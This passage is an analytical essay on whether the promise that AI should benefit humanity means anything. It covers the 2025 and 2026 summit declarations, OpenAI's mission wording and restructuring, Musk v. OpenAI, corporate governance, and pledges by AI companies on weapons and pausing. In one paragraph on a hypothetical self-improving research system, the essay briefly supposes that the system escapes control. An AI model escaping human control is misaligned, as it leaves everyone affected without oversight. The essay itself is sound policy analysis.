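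Their evidence on how companies steer discussion is weaker. They cite Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who called biased pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, so the episode shows little about what Google prefers to discuss when it has a choice. They argue more convincingly that a company that frightened the public about future AI would probably get more regulation now, not less.

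Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump has since revoked that order, but two later California laws support Swoboda and colleagues. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and, two weeks later, another on companion chatbots.

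Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't a fixed quantity. They cite evidence from 2023 that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while concern about extinction rose. But interest can hold steady while its share of attention falls. If newspapers used to print 100 articles a month on AI, 30 of them on ethics, and now print 300, still with 30 on ethics, the share has dropped from 30% to 10%. Ethicists have lost coverage only if they would otherwise have got some of the 200 additional articles. Experiments can test whether warnings about extinction make readers care less about present harms, but not how a ministry divides its time.

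Money is also harder to share than attention, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. Loi and colleagues put the AI safety research grants of one foundation, Open Philanthropy, at $336 million.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they grant that some distraction may occur. They are probably right about the sweeping version. The narrower claim that particular grants or hours of officials' time went to distant risks instead of present ones could well be true, but critics would have to show it case by case.

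The European guidelines are a counterexample. Metzinger wanted them to address both present and distant dangers, and he and others drafted the red lines and a section on long-term risks. The final text omits the red lines and mentions the long-term risks only in a footnote. Klöver and Fanta report that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, two members of the group with backgrounds in ethics, had threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in.

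### What governments signed in Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025, two governments refused to sign an appeal to AI that benefits humanity. This suggests that such appeals have some content, because a government would have little reason to refuse to sign an empty one.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) came out of a Paris meeting with participants from over 100 countries and covers only civil uses of AI. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the statement's priorities, including open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI, more international coordination, and avoiding market concentration. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories on the day, including China, France and India. Climate Action later counted 61, plus the European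 Union and the African Union Commission.

The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's statement. Reuters quoted a spokesperson for the British prime minister as saying that Britain would only sign up to initiatives "in the UK's national interest". The British government also said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The American government gave no immediate reason, but Vance had warned against excessive regulation at the summit.

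Britain's complaint that the text was too vague was therefore much like the critics' own. Britain also judged a promise to all people by what it would do for one country.

The statement doesn't oblige its signatories to do anything. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every delegation voted to endorse it as an "NBI", presumably a non-binding instrument. The statement did come with one concrete project, a "Public Interest AI Platform" set up to support public projects and reduce digital divides. A passage quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* credits the platform to "founding members", so a country could sign the statement without joining the platform.

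A year later, the next summit in the series met in New Delhi, the first to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) begins with an Indian maxim about the welfare and happiness of all, and states that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026) describes a shift from the earlier summits' emphasis on frontier risks and safety to economic growth and social inclusion.

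This time the United States and Britain both signed, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports that it emphasises respect for national sovereignty.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
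| Signatories | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 91 countries and international organisations |
| United States and Britain | Neither signed | Both signed |
| China | Signed | Signed |
| Who should benefit | "People and the planet" | "Humanity" |
| Notable emphasis | Avoiding market concentration | National sovereignty |
| Legal force | None | None |

The two summit texts named nearly the same beneficiaries, so the promise to benefit everyone is unlikely to be why the American and British governments stayed out of the first text. The more specific clauses are a likelier reason. Avoiding market concentration would hurt American technology companies more than most, whereas respect for sovereignty leaves each government to decide for itself. This is an inference, and both governments may also have wanted good relations with India. But it fits the critics' charge that nearly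 anyone can accept the general promise, and that disagreement starts over specific requirements.

China signed both texts and has its own version of the phrase. At the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, Xi Jinping said AI should be "for good and for all", and not a game for rich countries. Here "all" mainly means all countries. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 also opposed technological monopolies and barriers that disrupt the AI supply chain, in effect objecting to American export controls on chips. Amodei, by contrast, wants democracies to keep key equipment from their adversaries, and he also thinks his approach would be best for humanity.

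The Chinese initiative also asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty, so each government judges what benefits its own people. A Chinese citizen who thinks an AI system has harmed her would have to complain to her own government.

### One system judged four ways

Suppose a laboratory proposes to build an AI that automates AI research by choosing experiments, writing the code, running the tests and using the results to design its successor. The laboratory expects it to halve the time between model generations. An accelerationist, the head of the laboratory, a pro-human campaigner and a critic of the phrase all start from the sentence "AI should benefit humanity", but they fill in what it leaves unspecified in different ways.

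| | Who counts | What counts as a benefit | Compared with what | Who judges | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | People alive now, especially the sick | Earlier cures and more wealth | The same gains, later | Users and the market | Build it now |
| Laboratory head | Everyone | Those gains without a catastrophe | A careless rival building it first | Mostly the company | Build it with safeguards |
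| Pro-human campaigner | People as masters of their own affairs | Useful tools that people control | Nobody building it | The public and scientists | Don't build it |
| Critic | Particular groups who gain or lose | Results on a defined task | Other uses of the same money and power | The people affected, through public institutions | Not on the present case |

The accelerationist's answer depends on whether faster AI research leads to faster medicine. If clinical trials are what holds up new drugs, halving the time between models might bring a cure forward by only a few months. The argument for taking a risk would then be much weaker.

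The laboratory head's argument depends almost entirely on the possibility that the rival will build such a system. If all the other laboratories agreed not to build one, and inspectors could confirm that they hadn't, she would have to defend hers by its benefits alone. She could reasonably add that it might also speed up safety research.

The campaigner doesn't care which company is ahead, because *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* rules out systems designed to improve themselves autonomously. The laboratory might offer to have a person approve each successor system, but that person, like the overworked radiologist, might have only formal control, especially as the system's work outpaced her own.

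The critic would first ask what the system is for. Developing new models faster benefits the laboratory, but it has not yet helped any patient, and people living near its data centres may already be paying more for electricity. Gebru and Torres would probably reject the proposal outright, because a system built to produce ever more general systems has no defined task. Loi and colleagues want developers to assess effects on fundamental rights, and they would also ask why the public had no say.

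The critic's approach works best when the harm falls on people one can identify beforehand. If the system escaped control, everyone would be affected, and a careful study of electricity prices would not have covered the main danger. A critic who thinks that AI can't improve itself in this way may regard the project as a waste of money and power, and might even let the laboratory try at its own expense. The campaigner would not let it try, because if the critic were wrong, it might be too late to stop the system.

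## Whether the law can enforce a promise to benefit humanity

Jobin and colleagues found it unclear who should enforce most of the AI principles they reviewed. OpenAI's promise is different because OpenAI began as a charity and took donations and a tax exemption for the purpose of benefiting humanity. A charity that abandons its purpose breaks the law, at least in principle, whereas a company that breaks a promise made in an essay may lose some goodwill. Since 2023, OpenAI's directors, two state attorneys general and one of its donors have each tested how the law applies in practice.

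### What OpenAI told the tax authorities

American charities have to describe their mission or main activities in a yearly tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. Willison notes that the tax authorities can use these descriptions to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption.

| Tax years | Wording or change |
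|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", while staying "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build "safe AI technology"; share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | Drops the sentence about sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Changes the aim to building "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity; OpenAI will itself develop and deploy "safe AI technology" |
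| 2022–2023 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts everything except the mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI dropped "safely", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and the aim of spreading AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible.

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing, but the texts quoted in the article show it only in those for 2022 and 2023. Before 2022, OpenAI wrote of "safe AI technology", so it mentioned safety in every return until 2024. The headline's count is also one too high, because the nine returns contain six wordings and therefore five changes.

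Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletion first. He thinks it signals that OpenAI is putting profits ahead of the safety of its products. He also expects it to be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety if their mission doesn't mention it. When OpenAI announced its restructuring, it said it had rephrased the mission "to serve the same goal" and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". That explains the goal but doesn't address Ebrahim's point about accountability.

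Ebrahim may still be giving too much weight to a tax form, because a charity's directors are bound by the purpose in its certificate of incorporation. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the restructuring, quotes OpenAI's certificate as committing it to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not to advance "the private gain of any person". The 2024 return is closer to that text than the earlier returns were. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also describes the mission as including "safe development and distribution".

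The phrase about financial return had been out of date for years. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 but kept the phrase in its next five tax returns. In late 2024 it announced $6.6 billion in new funding, which according to Gioino would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. An organisation that accepts money on those terms needs to generate a financial return, so the shorter mission statement was at least more accurate.

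### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Suppose a woman gives a charity $1 million to run a public library, and the directors later turn the library into a gym and pay themselves well to manage it. The charity may hold her gift on a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use assets for the charitable purpose for which they were given.

The directors themselves are supposed to enforce this duty. They owe loyalty to the charity's purpose, so a director who objects can vote against the gym and, in many states, sue the others.

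If the directors all agree on the gym, the state attorney general can sue them. The beneficiary of a private trust, such as a grandchild, could sue directly. But a library's readers are an open-ended group, and if every reader could sue, the charity might spend its money on lawyers. American states therefore leave it to the attorney general to act for the readers.

A donor usually can't sue to enforce the terms of a gift, because the money stopped being hers when she gave it away. Courts make exceptions, for instance when she kept that right in a written agreement.

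Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI because it operates and holds charitable assets there. The law therefore gives two officials the role of judging whether OpenAI is serving humanity, but they are elected in states with a combined population of about 40 million, or half a percent of the world's population.

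### The board's dismissal of Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole business, and investors had no vote on the board. On 17 November, four of the six directors used that control to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. According to the letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This reading is defensible, because if directors of a charity meant to make AGI benefit humanity conclude that it is likely to do the opposite, they might serve its purpose best by closing it. But closing OpenAI would have achieved little if its staff had continued the same work at Microsoft. Within five days the board agreed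 to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

The directors could legally dismiss Altman but could not make the engineers stay. The engineers also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether the mission can be enforced, since the directors didn't publicly accuse Altman of betraying it when they dismissed him. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety.

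### The attorneys general's terms

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to transfer control of the business from its nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would pay for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, California's, pressed for changes, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. That month OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

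In October 2025, both officials agreed conditionally not to oppose the new plan. The California Attorney General (2025) set out his conditions in a signed memorandum, and Jennings announced similar ones a day later. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) analyses the result clause by clause. The table draws on all three documents.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limits |
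|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Other shareholders can remove directors too |
| Safety and security | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns | Other decisions, such as lobbying, aren't explicitly covered |
| Releasing models | A committee of the nonprofit can halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it | An unpublished document from September 2024 defines the committee's full powers |
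| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | The company writes the report |
| Changing the structure | The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of the company's mission | The state gets notice, not a veto |
| Disputes with California | A San Francisco court decides them | Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties |

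Not For Private Gain considered these terms a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. OpenAI had earlier reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which left open the possibility that OpenAI would never sell AGI if that was best for humanity. Not For Private Gain particularly regretted that the new structure has no such reservation.

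Press reports often confuse the nonprofit's control of the company with its shareholding. Gioino, for example, wrote that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, "ceded 74% control" because it owns 26% of the company. The 26% is a financial stake, worth about $130 billion at the time. The foundation appoints directors through a separate class of shares, called Class N, and would still appoint every director if OpenAI issued new shares and the foundation's stake fell to 15%. It would lose that right if it gave up its Class N shares, which its own board may decide to do, even if it kept its full 26%.

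The size of the foundation's stake does affect whether directors keep their seats. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a director, although shareholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and everyone votes, these other shareholders hold 74% of the votes and need 66.7%. About nine in ten of their votes would then have to go against a director whom the foundation supported, and Microsoft, with 27%, could block the removal by itself. If the foundation's stake fell to 15%, fewer than eight in ten of the other shareholders' votes would be enough.

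The foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or by about 17% a year. A committee of the foundation can halt a release, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

Overlapping boards are a more immediate problem. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI must have a second director who sits only on the foundation's board by late October 2026. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves, and the attorneys general require them to take yearly training on their separate duties.

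Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. He overlooks that the directors did dismiss the chief executive in November 2023. But they had to take him back within days, which is better evidence for Weissman's conclusion than the reason he gave.

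The attorneys general can step in if the foundation's directors neglect their duty. If the safety committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons, either attorney general could in principle sue, but would have to prove those reasons, mostly from OpenAI's own records. Not For Private Gain therefore wants the attorneys general to require the committee to document important decisions as it makes them. OpenAI has to pay for California's outside experts only when they review changes such as a sale of the company, so the state might have to pay for experts to examine a model.

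The two officials also described the beneficiaries differently. Jennings represents "all of humanity", while Bonta signed on behalf of "the People of the State of California". His first condition is that OpenAI keep both headquarters in California. An elected official can reasonably want jobs in his state, but none of the conditions is specifically for people in other countries, who make up most of humanity.

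### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to enforce the mission as a donor. He gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in Oakland, California, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant.

Three of Musk's claims went to trial in April 2026. He argued that OpenAI held his donations on a charitable trust and had broken it, that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had donated without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). If they were right about the donations, OpenAI would still have had a charitable purpose, but the attorneys general, not Musk, would have been responsible for enforcing it.

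Musk also had self-interested reasons to sue. In 2018, he proposed taking control of OpenAI or merging it into his car company, Tesla, according to the International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). OpenAI and its leaders accused him of suing to help his competing company, xAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025 and that OpenAI refused. A competitor may be right that a promise was broken, but a donor who wants to damage or buy a charity can't be relied on to protect its purpose.

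He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to order payments to OpenAI's nonprofit instead of to himself. Newspapers disagreed about how much:

- More than $100 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.
- $134 billion, according to The Decoder.
- $150 billion, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.
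- "Hundreds of billions", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, which adds that he also wanted to end OpenAI's for-profit status.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had divided the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, as the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* explains. Musk lost in the first phase, so the court never had to decide how much to award.

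On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The verdict was only advisory, because judges traditionally decide claims of this kind. Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), adopted it in a written order two days later.

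Under the verdict form, the jurors had to decide first whether the claims were too late and, if so, skip the questions about what OpenAI had done. They found that the claims were too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the judge didn't rule on it either. Because the verdict was only about timing, it doesn't support what either side said afterwards. Musk wrote that nobody following the case doubted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, while OpenAI's lead lawyer took the speed of the verdict as a sign that the lawsuit was contrived.

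Time limits on lawsuits make it hard for a donor to challenge a charity that changes gradually. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and completed its restructuring in 2025. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit was still in charge and that nobody had suffered any harm. A donor who waited until the harm was obvious could miss the deadline, as Musk did.

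State law gives California's attorney general ten years to bring a case over a breach of charitable trust. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, but only if the information OpenAI had given him was accurate, and he reserved his other rights. The memorandum also leaves other people's lawsuits unaffected. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, therefore had a point when he said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize" unlawful conduct through a deal, but the agreement doesn't show that the conduct was unlawful.

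Musk announced an appeal within hours of the verdict, and some headlines treated it as already under way. A party can usually appeal only when the whole case is over, and other parts of his lawsuit are unfinished. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal at once. According to Mondaq's account of the docket, which runs to 10 August 2026, she had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI has gone to the appeals court, but in a different case, about trade secrets.

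The unfinished parts of the case are the competition law claims, including claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted investors from backing their rivals, and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. In July the judge appointed a retired federal judge as mediator (NDTV Profit, *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*). If the two sides settle everything, the court will probably never decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promise.

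### What a court could decide

If Musk had sued in time, the jurors would have had to decide whether his donations created a trust, what its terms were, and whether the defendants had broken them or made money at the charity's expense. Courts regularly answer such questions using letters, accounts and contracts. The jurors wouldn't have had to decide whether OpenAI benefits humanity.

A court would find it much harder to decide whether releasing a particular model would benefit humanity. An accelerationist director might vote for release because the model could speed up medical research, while a more cautious director might vote against it because of the risk of catastrophe. Both could sincerely be serving the mission, and a judge who chose between them would be making AI policy. Judges usually avoid this by looking at how directors reached a decision, for example whether they informed themselves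 and whether they had something to gain.

Some parts of OpenAI's promise are far easier to enforce than others. A court can tell whether directors used a charity for private gain, whether the safety committee exists, and whether OpenAI gave California 21 days' notice. It has no comparable test for whether AGI benefits all of humanity. A director who took the safety rule seriously but misjudged a risk would probably not have broken the law.

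### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic has been one since it began. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the business, unlike a conventional corporation, has to advance its stated mission and consider everyone with a stake in the company.

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get. As Not For Private Gain explained in a follow-up letter, the directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate adds one. The attorneys general made OpenAI add such a duty for safety and security, but in decisions about pricing or advertising, its directors only have to balance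 the three interests.

Members of the public can't sue over a failure to balance, although someone harmed by a product can still sue for negligence, as with any company. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the $852 billion valuation reported during the trial, 2% of OpenAI was worth about $17 billion. A stock-market listing would therefore make suing much easier, since a campaign group could perhaps raise $2 million. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects decisions by informed directors without a conflict of interest unless no sensible person would approve them.

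A company can also give up the status. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, under a similar law, and dropped the status in 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI can't change its stated mission without the foundation's written approval, as long as the foundation keeps its Class N shares.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises it as one. It instead created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, which holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees, who own no shares in Anthropic themselves, are supposed to use this power to help the company pursue its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

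| | Main duty | Who can sue | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | To carry out its charitable purpose | Its directors, the attorneys general and, rarely, a donor | Departing from that purpose; California can also sue over its October 2025 terms |
| OpenAI Group, the company | To balance profit, people affected and the mission, but on safety to consider only the mission | The foundation and other large shareholders | Failing to balance, or putting profit before the mission on safety |
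| Anthropic | To balance profit, people affected and its stated purpose | Large shareholders | Failing to balance |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | To use its power over Anthropic's board for the trust's purpose | Anthropic and some long-standing shareholders | Trustees departing from that purpose |

Anthropic's arrangement keeps the people who choose directors further from the business than OpenAI's does. Its trustees have no shares that would gain from a fast release, while most directors of OpenAI's foundation also run the company. But the trustees could face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board did in 2023 if they appointed directors whom staff or investors refused to work with.

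Outsiders have less power to enforce Anthropic's arrangement than OpenAI's. OpenAI answers to two public officials who can take it to court, though they rarely do. If Anthropic's trustees stopped caring about humanity, only the company and certain groups of its shareholders could enforce the trust. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included that power in case the trust worked badly, but investors could also use it against trustees who put humanity ahead of investors' returns.

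## Whether the promise changes what companies build

Courts can enforce only a few parts of the promise to benefit humanity, so it also matters whether companies keep it when nobody forces them to. A promise constrains a company if it is part of the reason the company gives up something it would otherwise have built or sold.

Suppose a bakery promises never to sell cigarettes. If it never wanted to sell them, it gives up nothing by keeping its word. If it wanted to but the council refused it a licence, it loses sales because of the refusal. The promise makes a difference only if the bakery could have sold cigarettes at a profit and decided not to, at least partly because of the promise.

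Outsiders can usually see what a company gave up more easily than they can see why. Companies have several reasons for most decisions and choose which ones to publish. The best evidence therefore comes from cases where a company had made a specific commitment and keeping it became expensive. The general promise to benefit humanity is hard to test this way because a company can argue that almost any product does so.

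### OpenAI's pledge to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

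This pledge fits the argument from indispensability well. If what matters is that somebody careful builds AGI, OpenAI has no reason to insist on building it itself. But OpenAI decides whether the pledge applies, because it judges whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to succeeding. A chief executive who thought every rival less careful than his own company could keep competing forever without breaking his word. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions, so the pledge hasn't visibly required it to give anything up.

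Altman (2026), in the April post *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that these don't include the pledge to stop competing. Altman comes closest to that pledge when he says he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation, and he doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing.

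It is unclear whether the pledge still holds. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, which says it will guide the company throughout the development of AGI. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI (2026) had published a policy agenda that says the five new principles guide its work and doesn't mention the Charter. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but in his post he neither withdrew the pledge nor explained why he left it out.

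Altman could have respectably argued that joining two leading laboratories, as the Charter proposed, would further concentrate power over superintelligence. He now says that ordinary people should share that power and that a handful of companies should not hold it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* is more suspicious, treating the principles partly as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions, such as buying huge amounts of computing power despite its relatively small revenue. It also points out that Altman never mentions a market with many competing providers, so OpenAI can remain a central provider and still describe itself as spreading power.

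In February 2019, OpenAI cited its Charter as one reason for not publishing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. It feared people might use the model to produce fake text at scale, but released it in full nine months later. Holding the model back passes the test in a small way, though OpenAI had no product to sell at the time and gained a lot of publicity. Altman now calls the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry".

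### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's pledge may have cost it more. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

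The missing certifications weaken the case, because Google might have lost the bidding anyway. But it gave up a chance at a very large contract and cited a specific promise as part of its reason.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. In the post announcing the change, Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on AI that protects people and supports national security. Google still promised to build AI only where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

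Google kept its general promise to benefit humanity after dropping its list of things it would not build, and it could defend the change as beneficial. Someone who thinks well-armed democracies keep people safe can argue that helping to arm them benefits humanity. The list had ruled out that argument because it applied regardless of any good those things might do.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also banned military uses of their systems but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

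### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy describes the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable. In the original version, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

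Anthropic never announced a pause under the old pledge while it was in force, but the policy did affect how the company released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic introduced tighter security and stronger filters with the model in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Those measures cost money, but Anthropic still sold the model.

A pledge that depends on having a lead is weakest when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic can answer with the argument from indispensability, that stopping in a close race would only leave AGI to a less careful company. That may be true, but Anthropic also had strong competitors in 2023, when it made the pledge without this condition. By 2026 it had far more revenue to lose by pausing.

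Reviewers grading companies for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. In June 2026 the heads of several laboratories endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if their rivals stopped at the same time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same month that it dropped the pledge to pause, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it kept another commitment. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, Anthropic's model, but Anthropic insisted on limits concerning autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Desmarais reported that OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon instead on 28 February.

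On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, went further and barred Anthropic from his department's supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged both decisions in court and kept its limits.

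Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California found that the first designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary, so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. Anthropic has challenged that ruling too, but federal contractors who rely on Claude remain exposed unless it succeeds, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published on 13 November.

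The California judge thought the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy, while the appeals court thought the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. On either view, Anthropic lost business because of a position it took on how people should use AI.

It is harder to show that the promise to benefit humanity was part of Anthropic's reason for refusing. The two limits are one interpretation of that promise, and Anthropic could have sold Claude without them, but it also had something to gain from refusing. Desmarais writes that some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude after OpenAI signed its deal, and employees who had joined Anthropic for its mission might have left if it had given in. These motives don't really compete with the promise, though, because customers and employees were rewarding Anthropic for doing what it had said it would,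 which gives a company a lasting reason to keep its word.

The contract was worth up to $200 million, or 0.025% of the roughly $800 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in April. Anthropic also accepted the risk of exclusion from other companies' defence work, which could cost it much more. But a long pause in training would have threatened the whole business, which may be why Anthropic kept its limits on military use and gave up its pledge to pause.

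Anthropic's limits also permitted a great deal. The Future of Life Institute reports that journalists pressed Amodei on his company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use didn't violate the limits because a human had made the final decision. That reassurance depends on how much the human could check, as it does with the radiologist who approves hundreds of scans a day, and a company that doesn't know what its customer is doing can't verify that.

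Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from buying AI. Whether the refusal protected anyone depends on the terms OpenAI accepted and how well OpenAI can enforce them.

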